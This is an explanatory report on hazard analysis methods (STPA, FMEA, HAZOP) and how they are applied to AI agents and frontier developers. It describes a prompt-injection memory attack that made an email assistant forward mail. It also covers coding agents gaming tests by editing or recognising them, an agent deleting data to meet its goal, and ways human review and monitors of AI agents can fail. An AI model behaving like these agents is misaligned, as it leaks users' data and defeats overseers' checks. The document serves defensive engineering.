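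These eight hazards contradict the claim that STPA always finds everything the older methods do. A defender of STPA could reply that a better analyst would have found them. The researcher who used STPA had at most five years of experience, while the one who used FMEA had 20 years in industry. But if every miss is the analyst's fault, no experiment could count against STPA, and FMEA's misses could be excused the same way. A more careful FMEA could have included unwanted braking, which Sulaman and colleagues use as an example when they explain the method.

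Sulaman and colleagues also sorted the hazards by type to test the claim that older methods cannot find software errors. FMEA found many, but STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for signals that arrive late or not at all. Neither method identified any human errors, perhaps because the driver has little to do in such a system.

In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023), one team applied STPA and another applied HAZOP to driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port. Again the teams took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios. The overlap is not very surprising, since HAZOP guide words such as "early" and "late" prompt much the same questions as STPA's four types of unsafe control action. The teams had also exchanged some ideas at the start, when they agreed on what the system included.

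Heikkilä and colleagues still saw one clear difference. Unlike HAZOP, STPA helps analysts find systems that are dangerous even when they work as designed, like the train on the viaduct. This supports a narrower claim than the handbook's: STPA is better at revealing this kind of danger, but not necessarily others.

### Two teams, one method

Two lists may differ because of the people who made them rather than the method they used. Measuring how much the people matter requires two teams to use the same method on the same subject.

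In 2009, Shebl, Franklin and Barber had two teams at two English hospitals each carry out an FMEA of how staff use the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed about 50 failures, but only 17 were on both lists. Westgard reports in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012) that the teams named 21 and 32 causes, with ten in common, and made 26 and 39 recommendations, with nine in common. They also disagreed on which five failures were most important.

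So each team's list contained only about a third of the failures on the other's. In the study by Sulaman and colleagues, the two analysts used different methods but agreed on more than half of their hazards. The subjects were too different for an exact comparison, but people using the same method can evidently disagree at least as much as people using different ones. With one analyst per method, Sulaman and colleagues could not separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner could partly separate them, because each of their groups used all three methods.

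For *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) ran two workshops at a service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One workshop used a version of FMEA designed for health care. The other used a quicker technique called SWIFT, in which the organisers go through the work step by step and ask "what if?" Each workshop had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. The FMEA workshop identified 72 risks in six hours, and the SWIFT workshop identified 61 in two. Fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other, although the same people led both workshops on the same day. Neither list overlapped much with the risks the service already knew of from earlier incidents, staff interviews and board meetings.

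Part of this disagreement comes from how people compare lists. Two researchers independently judged which risks matched, and their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.48 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They then added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining cases by discussion. One difficulty was that the SWIFT group listed "patient is unaware of invite" as one risk, while the FMEA group listed two risks, one for invitations from the hospital and one for those from the community service.

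The collision avoidance study has similar problems. Its STPA list includes wrong input from the object detection system, and its FMEA list includes a faulty radar and camera, which are parts of that system. Sulaman and colleagues counted these as separate hazards, but another reader might well have treated them as the same one. A difference of one or two hazards between methods therefore means very little.

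Jouko Suokas, in Finland, was probably the first researcher to study this question. In *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas had analysts independently examine the same object using HAZOP and another method. Suokas attributed many of the omissions to analysts searching by rules of thumb rather than by a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

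### Estimating what nobody found

Two independent lists can also give an idea of how much is missing from both. Biologists count animals the same way. They catch some, tag them and let them go, and later catch some more. If half the animals in the later catch have tags, the biologists had probably tagged about half the population.

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, applied this to hazards:

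N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of hazards on the two lists, N₁₂ is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose one team lists 20 ways the invented train's doors could become dangerous, a second team lists 24, and 16 are on both lists. The second team found 16 of the first team's 20, or 80%. If it also found 80% of all the hazards, its 24 are 80% of the total, so the total is 30. Together the teams found 28, which leaves two that neither found.

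Caseley and colleagues tried the formula on two contractors competing to supply equipment for a military vehicle. Both had experienced safety engineers, and they spent almost the same number of hours on the early safety work. One independent auditor compared the lists midway through the assessment, and another compared them at the end without knowing the earlier results. The bottom two rows of the table show what the auditors found, and the other rows give the same formula's results for the hospital teams and the collision avoidance system.

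| Comparison | On each list | On both | Different hazards found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospital teams, both using FMEA | About 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 |
| Collision avoidance, STPA and FMEA | 22 and 21 | 13 | 30 | 36 |
| Two defence contractors, midway | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 68 |
| The same contractors, at the end | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 47 |

On these estimates, the two hospital teams together missed 64 failures, and each found only about a third of the total. The contractors did much better. By the end, each had found more than 85% of the estimated total, and perhaps only one hazard was missing from both lists. Even so, they could miss surprisingly simple hazards. One left out excessive vibration and the other left out poor ventilation. They also disagreed about the severity of 12 of the 35 hazards that both had listed. In two cases, one contractor rated the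 hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Some of the disagreements had a good reason, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs.

The formula assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently, but neither is quite true. Obvious hazards end up on both lists, which makes the overlap larger and the estimated total too low. If two teams go through the parts of the train and produce identical worksheets, the formula gives the number missed as zero, although the viaduct is on neither list. STPA and FMEA direct analysts to different places, so the overlap between their lists may be small and the estimate too high. The estimate will also be too high if whoever compares the lists fails to notice that two differently worded entries mean the same thing.

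A high estimate is therefore a useful warning once someone has checked the matching. A low estimate is much weaker evidence that the teams missed little, especially if both used the same method.

### Comparing the lists with real accidents

One way around this problem is to use accident records, which can include dangers that no analyst thought of. Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of accidents and disturbances at seven Finnish process plants, and 18 more from a database. They then judged which contributing factors an analyst would have identified with each of four methods: HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis (which covers human errors) and MORT (which covers management failings).

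The overall figure was 55%, with 66% for physical factors, 49% for human factors, and only 33% for management and information factors. The hardest to identify were maintenance errors, design errors, and cases where staff misunderstood the state of the process. The methods covered management mainly in general terms. For example, an analyst might have written that supervision could be poor without foreseeing the particular lapse that led to the accident.

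These figures depend on Suokas and Pyy's judgement of what the methods would have revealed, because they did not have teams analyse the plants. That is hard to judge fairly when the outcome is known. Once we have read that a valve stuck, it seems obvious that a HAZOP team would have discussed it, so the true figure could well be below 55%.

STPA did not exist in 1988, and its supporters could fairly say that it was designed to improve the weak results for people and management. We cannot tell from the figures whether it does. A good test would be to give STPA and HAZOP teams the plans of plants that have had accidents, withhold the accident reports, and see which causes they find. Leveson and Thomas mention this kind of test in their handbook. If they published the details, it would be much more persuasive than another comparison of list lengths.

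Shebl and colleagues did compare real analyses with real events. They searched three years of incident reports from the same hospitals and found 22 incidents with the two antibiotics that fell within the scope of the FMEAs. The teams had foreseen the type of incident in 13 of the 22 cases (59%). With so few incidents, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 77%.

Seven of the nine incidents the teams had not foreseen were missed doses. In the other two, the drug chart gave the wrong route (the way the drug enters the body). One extra row in the worksheet, "the patient does not receive the dose", would have raised the number of incidents foreseen from 13 to 20 out of 22. SHARD, STPA and the Department of Defense's checklist for FMEA all prompt analysts to consider omissions. The teams had relied on their knowledge of the work, and they would probably have done better if they had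 also asked, at every step, what would happen if nobody did it.

The incident reports are a poor measure of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues cite one study in which a reporting system picked up only about 6% of the harmful events that researchers found in patients' records, and another in which staff reported just 1% of prescribing errors. A nurse may report a missed dose because the empty box on the chart is easy to see, while a dose that was slightly too high may go unnoticed. The 59% is therefore the share of reported incidents that the teams had foreseen. The share of all failures they foresaw could be higher or lower.

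### What a second analysis adds

Despite their faults, these studies all indicate that one team using one method misses a lot. The easiest remedy is to have another team repeat the analysis without seeing the first list. In the hospitals, this raised the number of different failures found from 50 to 83. For the collision avoidance system, adding FMEA raised the number from 22 to 30. Potts and colleagues recommend using several methods for the same reason, and Sulaman and colleagues found that FMEA and STPA complemented each other.

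The studies do not show whether the gain comes from using another method or from using other people. Finding out would require several teams for each method, all working on the same system. Until researchers do this on a reasonable scale, it makes sense to change both the method and the team. A second team using the same method will catch many oversights, but it may also miss whatever the method tends to miss. Two teams are less likely to miss the same things if one uses FMEA and the other uses STPA.

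According to figures that Westgard quotes, a hospital FMEA takes an average of eight people and eight 90-minute meetings, or 96 hours of staff time. Repeating the whole analysis would double that. A quick method such as SWIFT may be a good compromise, since it produced 61 risks in a third of the time of the FMEA workshop. Some of the workshop's extra time, however, went to scoring the risks.

Adding another method does not guarantee a complete list either. In *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (2017), Cameron, Mannan and colleagues call hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and warn that neither HAZOP nor FMEA guarantees completeness. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (2016), Ladkin disputes the view that completeness is impossible, arguing that any decent method comes with at least an informal test of relative completeness.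 Both positions are reasonable, since obstacle analysis, for example, has such a test, but analysts can pass it without having thought of aquaplaning.

These tests are still useful because they show where to look for gaps. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, proposes a more formal way to work out the causes of an unsafe command, partly so that reviewers can check the scenarios for completeness. Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asks that analysts know which types of hazard they have not investigated. A team analysing the train might record that it has not looked at maintenance errors, which were among the hardest factors to identify in the Finnish plants. The railway could then ask someone who knows the depot to examine them.

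The most useful entries are often those that appear on only one of the lists. Some of these will be duplicates in different words, and some will apply to only one design, but the rest are dangers that a competent team missed. At the end of the defence competition, the Ministry of Defence told the winning contractor about some of its possible omissions. A railway with two teams can do the same without a competition, and can add every incident from its records that neither team foresaw.

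## How are the failure modes of AI models turned into requirements?

When a train door opens at the wrong moment, engineers can check the specification for what the door should have done. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, has no full specification. Its developers can list some outputs that are clearly wrong, but nobody can define in advance which summaries are acceptable for every possible email. Engineers can still ask what condition would have prevented a failure. The answer is often less definite than for a speed sensor, and the resulting requirement may apply to the software around the model instead of the model itself.

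### What a trained model changes

An email assistant can serve as an example. Like the train, it is invented, and so are its figures. A language model reads a company's incoming mail, searches the company's files, and writes and sends replies. Developers use the term "agent" for a system like this, which acts through software tools as well as producing text.

The assistant's error rate depends on the mail it receives. Suppose it sorts 99% of routine messages correctly but only 70% of legal ones. In a company where 5% of the mail is legal, it gets about 2.5% of messages wrong. In a law firm where half the mail is legal, the same model gets 15.5% wrong. A speed sensor also fails more often in some conditions, but engineers can find its limit by cooling it in a chamber. They can't find the assistant's limit this way because they have no comparable scale for how difficult an email is.

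Average accuracy can hide where a system fails. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) warn in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* that a system with 87% average accuracy may do well on routine tasks but fail unpredictably on the complex ones that carry the most risk.

Averages are even less informative when attackers are searching for inputs that make the model fail. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) therefore uses strategies that don't require probabilities, including FMEA and HAZOP, to analyze language models.

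During training, developers reward a model for outputs that score well, for instance on automatic tests or with human raters. The score is only a proxy for the result they want, so a model can learn to raise it without producing that result.

### Where the failure modes come from

Red-teaming, in which people attack a system on purpose to see how it fails, is one way to find an agent's failure modes, which the team building it can't look up in a parts catalogue. Red teams mostly find attacks, since that is what they look for.

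*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) draws on 185 research papers and 547 confirmed safety failures of coding agents from public bug reports on GitHub. The most consequential failures happened during ordinary tasks, without any attacker. Some agents misread their instructions or lacked information about their surroundings, and others put appearing to succeed ahead of doing the job. The last type is probably underreported, because users who believe the job is done have no reason to report a bug.

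Reading transcripts can reveal failures that nobody reported. For *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), researchers read 900 records of three models working on ten kinds of task. The models sometimes guessed at data they could have looked up, or reasoned correctly but got the final output wrong. Reading transcripts is slow and covers only the tasks the researchers chose.

Published lists collect such findings for other developers. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) describes fifteen failure modes. One of them, which train parts rarely have, occurs when the supplier updates the model and something that used to work stops working.

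### Microsoft's list for agents

Microsoft's AI Red Team wrote one of the more detailed lists of failure modes. Bryan, Severi and colleagues published the first version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* in April 2025 and call their method a failure mode and effects analysis. They tried to make existing agents fail, reviewed code, and studied research on agents that did not exist yet. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), they also interviewed outside developers and had groups across the company check the list.

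The list has 27 failure modes in four categories:

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 6, such as a false agent that takes the name of a real one | 4, such as an agent that puts its objective ahead of people's safety |
| Known from other AI systems, but more serious in agents | 10, such as instructions hidden in outside text | 7, such as hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements |

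An entry describes the failure, its effects and a sample scenario, much like a row in an FMEA worksheet, but has no scores for severity or frequency. Omitting them is sensible for a general list, because hidden instructions matter far more to an agent that can make payments than to one that recommends films.

Bryan and colleagues group their design measures under seven headings. Each agent should have its own identity, so that developers can limit its permissions and trace its actions. Other measures restrict who can write to an agent's memory, isolate the agent from systems it doesn't need, and set fixed rules for which tools it can use and when. The remaining headings cover consent screens, logs and the handling of outside text.

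Most of these are not yet requirements, because no test could show that a developer has failed to meet them. For example, "carefully consider agent identity" would have to become a rule that a tester could check, such as that the log must record which agent took each action. The list saves engineers some of the work of filling in a worksheet, but they still have to derive the requirements for their own system.

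### FMEA on language models and agents

Other papers include more of the worksheet's columns. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) links each failure mode to its causes, signals that would reveal it and possible controls. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates severity, but describes its ratings as illustrative, unvalidated judgements.

Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) tested their scales in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*. Eight experts listed 14 failure modes for hospital discharge summaries written by a language model, with five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. Reviewers then used the list and scales to assess 36 summaries based on the records of four patients in Geneva. After two rounds, they agreed moderately to substantially on which failures were present, and well on severity and detectability. They rated the method's ease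 of use 79.2 out of 100. Their agreement is an advance on unvalidated ratings, but four patients are too few to show which failures are common or whether the list is missing any.

Boston and colleagues used severity levels from FMEA to sort warnings about an agent that audits company accounts. They generated a clean set of financial documents for each of 120 fictional companies and a second set with one planted error for 100 of them, which gave 220 runs. Automatic monitors produced 10,453 findings, and a rule based on severity sent 243 of them to people.

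Boston and colleagues present this as a 43-fold reduction in review work. But 220 of the 243 findings came from a single monitor, which was reacting to hidden files that the test software had counted by mistake. The planted errors made no detectable difference to the monitors because the agent treated every document as an invoice, which triggered the same warnings on clean and faulty sets. The rule had classed those warnings as marginal, so more than 10,000 findings about the agent's most basic defect were not sent for human review.

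The defect leads to a simple requirement that the agent pass each document's type to the program that extracts the figures. The experiment is a good argument for fixing such defects before looking for subtle errors, but it gives little reason to let severity alone decide which warnings people see, since 10,000 identical marginal warnings may have one serious cause.

### One hidden instruction, two requirements

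Bryan and colleagues also tested an email assistant with a memory. An attacker's message contained an instruction to forward mail on a certain subject to an outsider, and the assistant stored the instruction. It then forwarded four of ten later messages on that subject, and had not checked its memory for the other six. The researchers then told the assistant to check its memory before replying, as a developer might do to improve its answers, and the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time.

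For the invented assistant, the worksheet row might be "the model treats text in a message as a command from the user". The effect is that a confidential file leaves the company, and nobody notices until the outsider uses it. No harm would follow if the model ignored the instruction or if the instruction could not cause anything to be sent, so each of these conditions becomes a requirement.

The obvious requirement is "the model shall refuse instructions that arrive inside messages". A model can meet this only with some probability, because it receives both the user's request and an outsider's message as text and can't reliably tell instructions from data. If each of an attacker's 200 different messages has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. To bring that below 1%, the model could fail at most about once in 20,000 attempts. Demonstrating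 such a rate would take about 60,000 attempts without a failure, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

The alternative requirement is that text from outside shall not be able to trigger sending. Ordinary software can enforce this, because the model can only output a request to send a message, which the software then accepts or rejects. A first draft might read: "While the model is processing a message from outside, the mail program shall not send anything at the model's request."

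This draft has the same flaw as the first version of the door check, which did not keep a record that the sensors had disagreed. An outside message can leave a note in the assistant's memory. When the model reads the note the next day while working on something else, no outside message is present, so the mail program sends the file. The software therefore has to label outside text and keep the label on anything the model writes after reading that text.

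With that change, the assistant can hardly ever send anything, because its job is to answer mail from outside. The designers can let the user approve each message, but approval can fail too. In Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), which reports on a year of red-teaming, getting round human approval was the most consistently exploited failure mode. Some attacks wore users down with requests until they approved one without reading it. Microsoft recommends basing the approval screen on what the agent is about to do, and not on the agent's own description of it. A better version of the requirement might read:

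> If the model has read any text from outside the company, directly or through stored notes, the mail program shall save the model's messages as drafts. It shall send a draft only when the user presses Send on a screen that the mail program produces and that shows the full text, every attachment and every recipient.

To check this, a tester replaces the model with a small program that asks to send a file at every opportunity. The tester feeds in one outside message, waits a day, and starts a new task that uses the stored notes. The test fails if anything leaves the company without someone pressing the button. Because the program obeys every attack, the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists them, and the company doesn't have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.

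The tester also has to try every other way the assistant could leak information. An assistant that can't send mail might still put a confidential sentence in a calendar invitation or in a web address it opens, so the requirement needs to cover any tool that passes information to an outsider.

If the assistant writes 40 replies a day, the user has to read and approve 40 drafts, and may soon stop reading them. The designers could let the assistant send one kind of message without approval, a fixed acknowledgement that goes only to the original sender. Outside text can then trigger this message but can't change its wording or recipient.

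### When each form is right

A requirement is better placed on the surrounding software when that software can recognise the forbidden event without understanding any text, as it can with sending, deleting and paying.

A mail program cannot detect whether a polite reply gives away a business plan. If an attacker persuades the model to draft a reply that includes the plan, the user may approve it. For failures like this, which depend on what the text means, engineers need a requirement on the model, even though the model will sometimes violate it. If the model leaks something in 1% of attacks and the user overlooks one leak in ten, one attack in 1,000 succeeds, provided the two failures are independent. They may not be, because an attacker can word a message to deceive both the model and the user.

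Some requirements concern neither the model nor the software. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, analysed a system that searches an aerospace organisation's weekly reports for signs of risk. They listed what could enforce each requirement:

| Hazard | What can enforce the requirement |
|---|---|
| The system raises too many false alarms | Criteria that the model must meet before its developers stop tuning it |
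| The system reveals confidential information | Access controls and firewalls |
| Managers leave bad news out of their reports | Guidance from the chief engineer's office |

The last row is easy to miss when everyone is looking at the model, but the model can't flag a risk that nobody wrote down, however accurate it is.

A requirement on a model has to state a rate and the inputs it applies to. In medical notes, for example, most of the possible harm comes from what the notes say. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports results from Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models. They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment, which is about 0.65% of all sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are spread evenly,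 about one note in eight contains a serious error.

A hospital might therefore require:

> At most 1% of notes shall contain a serious invented statement when clinicians check a random sample of 1,000 from the wards that will use the model. The hospital shall repeat the check after every change to the model or its instructions. A doctor shall approve each note before anyone acts on it.

The check has to be repeated because a small change can have a large effect, as it did when Bryan and colleagues told their assistant to consult its memory. The sample has to come from the wards that will use the model because performance can differ between settings, just as the assistant's results in an ordinary company are a poor guide to how it would perform in a law firm. A doctor has to approve the notes because some will still be wrong.

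### Agents that meet the wrong goal

In one scenario that Bryan and colleagues describe, an agent's job is to add new entries to a database. When storage runs low, it deletes all the old entries to make room. The agent has met its objective as written, much as the train's controller did on the viaduct, so a requirement that it "shall follow its objective" would not prevent the deletion.

Obstacle analysis suggests a way to correct this. The owner's full goal is to add new entries and keep the old ones, and a full disk is an obstacle to it. The software can enforce the missing half, keeping the old entries, by denying the agent permission to delete. A second requirement then has to state what the agent does when space runs out, such as stop and alert the owner.

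A harder case is an agent that learns to satisfy whatever measure is used to judge its success. Suppose developers reward a coding agent when its program passes a set of tests. The agent could earn the reward by writing a correct program or by editing the tests. For a pass to be evidence that the program is correct, the agent must have no control over how its work is measured. This is another independence property, and developers can easily enforce part of it by denying the agent write access to the tests and having a separate system run them on its own copy of the program.

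The agent could still write a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. To detect this, the developers can keep some tests secret. If the program passes every visible test but only 70% of the secret ones, it probably doesn't do what it was meant to do. Once the developers use the secret tests to reward the model in training, they need new ones.

Such checks make some ways of gaming a score impossible and others easier to detect, but they do not remove the tendency to game it. They are weakest where no test can establish the right answer, as with advice or a long report. In those cases, developers depend on people who can judge the work.

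### Hazard analysis for a trail recommender

An analysis that starts from losses doesn't need a list of known AI failures. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, February 2025) argues that developers should apply hazard analysis to any product that uses machine learning, including harmless-looking ones. As an example, it applies a modified form of STPA to a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. People made the main decisions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o for much of the writing.

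Their main change was to include losses that safety engineers usually leave out, such as poor personalisation or lack of involvement by local businesses. GPT-4o helped them list 20 groups with an interest in the product, then 145 losses, then 1,159 hazards. It merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

They next looked for controllers, meaning anything that enforces a requirement, from a software check to a person. Using the model, they found 10 to 15 possible designs per hazard, and they worked out designs for three hazards: poor personalisation, no central monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They then examined how the new controls could fail. Nothing in their monitoring plan ensured that an operator would regularly look at the dashboard, so they proposed automatic alerts, a process for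 removing false alarms, and monthly meetings with the operator.

Several of the 50 entries would not count as hazards under Leveson and Thomas's rules. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing solution. Leveson and Thomas also recommend listing only about seven to ten hazards, partly because a serious one can be passed over in a longer list. One entry, that the system recommends trails during hazardous conditions, describes something that could kill someone. Hong and colleagues cite it as a hazard they would not have anticipated without the analysis, but it is not one of the three they took further.

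It would have led to requirements of both forms. The software could check every trail in the model's answer against an official list of closed trails and remove any match. It couldn't check whether a trail is "easy enough for small children", so the requirement for that claim would have to limit how often the model gets it wrong.

This position paper uses one example to show that a language model makes a broad analysis easy to produce. Hong and colleagues did not measure how many of the hazards were realistic or how many were missing. They warn that the output can quickly become unmanageable, and that developers without safety training may do a superficial analysis.

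### Language models as analysts

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the quality of a model's STPA output in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's brake controls from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, along with losses and hazards. People familiar with STPA judged 39 of the 50 unsafe control actions that GPT-4o generated, and 49 of the 50 causal scenarios, to be correct and useful.

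The count of 49 useful scenarios is too high, because 22 of the scenarios were about hazards from other systems. One was about a satellite losing its communications, which is irrelevant to an aircraft's brakes. The paper defines a scenario that does not pertain to the system as incorrect, so at most 27 of the 50 were useful, or 54%. That is close to the results of two earlier studies that Raeisdanaei and colleagues cite, in which about half of the output or less was correct. The prompt was partly responsible, since the researchers had included the irrelevant hazards in it.

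The handbook is public, so GPT-4o may have seen the example during training. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes. Nobody in the experiment counted the dangers missing from the output, and using a newer model would not fix that gap.

*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital study of software that plans radiotherapy. Experts had already carried out two FMEAs of the software, one of which found 290 possible failure modes. Team members then used four language models to look for new ones and got 190 suggestions. They discarded 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that were not in the earlier analyses.

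Only three of the 79 exceeded the team's high-risk threshold, a risk priority number of 125. All three involved people assuming that somebody else, or the software, had checked the plan. Two groups of users in South Africa found this plausible, although their own procedures guard against it. Finding three more serious failures is a good result for a system that experts had already studied twice. But the team guided the models through many rounds of questions, and a new human team might also have found new failures, as second teams generally do.

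The models were much worse at scoring:

| Average score for the 79 failure modes | Language models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Occurrence | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Detectability (higher means harder to detect) | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| Risk priority number | 110 | 36 |

Experts can be wrong too, but they knew which checks the clinics already had. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) likewise lists inconsistent scores as a limitation of language models. *AI-driven FMEA*, by contrast, reports significant gains in speed, accuracy and reliability over traditional methods.

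Nair and colleagues removed every known failure mode from the models' output before the detailed review, so their results do not show how many of the experts' 290 failure modes the models would have found. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the workflow description without the earlier worksheets and counting the matches. If it found 200 of the 290, an analyst who relied on it alone would miss nearly a third of what experts already knew. Until someone publishes such a count for current models, the safest way to use a language model is to add its output to a list that people have made themselves.

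### When the list is out of date

A common objection to all lists of failure modes is that they quickly become outdated, and Microsoft's experience supports it. The company's Red Team added seven failure modes to its list fourteen months after the first version. The team's tests had confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others, and revealed failures that nobody had anticipated. Agents that operate a computer through its screen had also come into general use, and many developers had adopted the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. Researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in software for that protocol in 2025 alone.

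Requirements can last longer than the lists they came from. The requirement that outside text must not trigger sending came from a failure mode in the 2025 list, and it also deals with several of the additions:

| Failure mode added in 2026 | Does the sending requirement cover it? |
|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in images or on a screen | Yes, if images count as outside text |
| Outside text early in a session that influences later steps | Yes, because the label stays |
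| Instructions that quietly change the agent's goal | Yes for sending, but not for other work |
| Abuse of plugins and tool connections | Only if tool descriptions count as outside text |
| Compromised components from a supplier | Not if the component can send data itself |
| An agent that claims authority it doesn't have | Only if messages from other agents count as outside text |
| Disclosure of how the system works | Not if the user approves a reply that contains it |

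The requirement covers so much because it restricts an action, however the attacker hides the instruction. A filter that blocks known attack phrases would need an update for nearly every row. The table also shows that the company should define "outside" carefully and extend it to tool descriptions and other agents.

Connecting agents can create dangers that lists of single-agent failure modes don't include. Gradient Institute (2025) warns that a group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources gives examples from the same report, including communication breakdowns that spread and shared blind spots.

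New abilities also bring new losses. If the assistant gains access to the company's bank account, the rule about sending mail doesn't protect the money. The software can refuse any tool that analysts haven't examined, so that they have to revisit the list of losses when a tool is added. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026*, the company redesigned its internal standard so that requirements adapt more easily to new capabilities, and supported nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in a year.

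Sharing failures between organisations can shorten the delay. *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy* describes a prototype database that combines failure modes from several FMEA studies and lets users submit new ones. Agent developers could do the same, although a company may hesitate to publish a weakness before it has a fix.

The sending requirement assumes that the model can act only through the tools it has been given, and this assumption becomes riskier as models improve. A model that is good at finding security flaws might break into the mail program and send a message without anyone pressing Send, and the simple stand-in from the test would never reveal this. The company can add a firewall that the mail program doesn't control. It should also have a red team check whether each new model can get past both the mail program and the firewall.

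## What do hazard analysis and fault trees add for developers of frontier AI?

Hazard analysis can cover people and departments as well as machines, so engineers can also apply it to the developers of frontier AI, the companies that train the most capable models. A requirement on the model or its mail program does little good if nobody in the company has the job of checking it. Before a company releases a new model, someone also has to decide whether it needs another round of red-teaming, and someone has to be able to stop the release if the results are bad.

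### A coding agent with access to the company's own code

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent can change the company's codebase and potentially the systems that train and test AI models. The paper reconstructs the safeguards from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. Automated monitors read the agent's sessions, a small team examines tens of flagged cases a week, and engineers review the agent's code before it joins the shared codebase.

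The danger they studied is loss of control, which they define as a state in which people can no longer reliably restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. "In time" matters because a stop command that arrives after the damage is useless.

They used three methods. The first was STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), in which analysts look for gaps in a description of how a system is supposed to run. No developer publishes such a description, so they assembled one from safety frameworks, risk reports and laws. For each decision, they recorded in a table who or what makes it, what it affects and what feedback the decision-maker receives. The table had 21 rows, and they found about 50 gaps.

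Four of the rows list no one in charge. They cover the rules on what the agent may access, catastrophic risk assessment, the power to pause a model, and incident reporting. The documents also describe software that enforces rules, such as a list of permitted commands, without identifying who keeps the rules up to date. These are gaps in the public record, and the companies may well have filled them internally.

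Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can expand a model's deployment but nobody who can reduce it. Their own table partly contradicts this, since it lists the senior safety officer as having the power to restrict deployment. But the documents still don't name anyone who can pause a model already in use.

In the second method, STPA, one unsafe control action is that the safety team stops the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may have been waiting for permission, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue.

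For the third, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), analysts describe the work as linked activities and ask what happens when ordinary variations in several of them coincide. This produced four patterns:

- **Drift.** Exceptions pile up, staff remove alerts that never seem to matter, and reviewers get more code to check. The same pressures weaken every safeguard at once, much as they did on Rasmussen's ferry.
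- **A new model.** The agent's abilities change overnight, but the monitors are still set up for the old model.
- **Saturation.** The agent writes more and more of the tests and documentation that people later use to judge its work.
- **Anchoring.** Reviewers read the agent's explanation with the code, and end up confirming the explanation instead of checking the code.

The resulting constraints still need work before anyone can test them. One says that the time needed to detect and stop a problem must be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. In the published accounts, a person sees a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. If the company can release the agent's code after five minutes, the review comes 25 minutes too late. A testable version might read:

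> The release system shall hold every change written by an agent until the monitor has assessed the whole session. If the monitor raises an alert, the system shall hold the change until the safety officer on duty approves or rejects it.

A tester can check this requirement by delaying the monitor by two hours and confirming that the system releases nothing. The requirement covers delay (the code waits), feedback (the result must arrive) and responsibility (a named role decides). It doesn't cover commands that the agent runs during the session, which need a monitor that can block them immediately.

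Carlucci and colleagues set fault trees and FMEA aside because these methods trace accidents to failed parts, and because a gradual loss of control may have no clear trigger. This is too strict, since an FMEA worksheet could easily include "the monitor's result arrives after the release", and Ericson's fault trees include parts that work properly but at the wrong time. The objection is stronger for drift, where no single change looks like a failure. Carlucci and colleagues did not try the older methods on the same scenario, so we cannot tell from their study what those methods would have missed.

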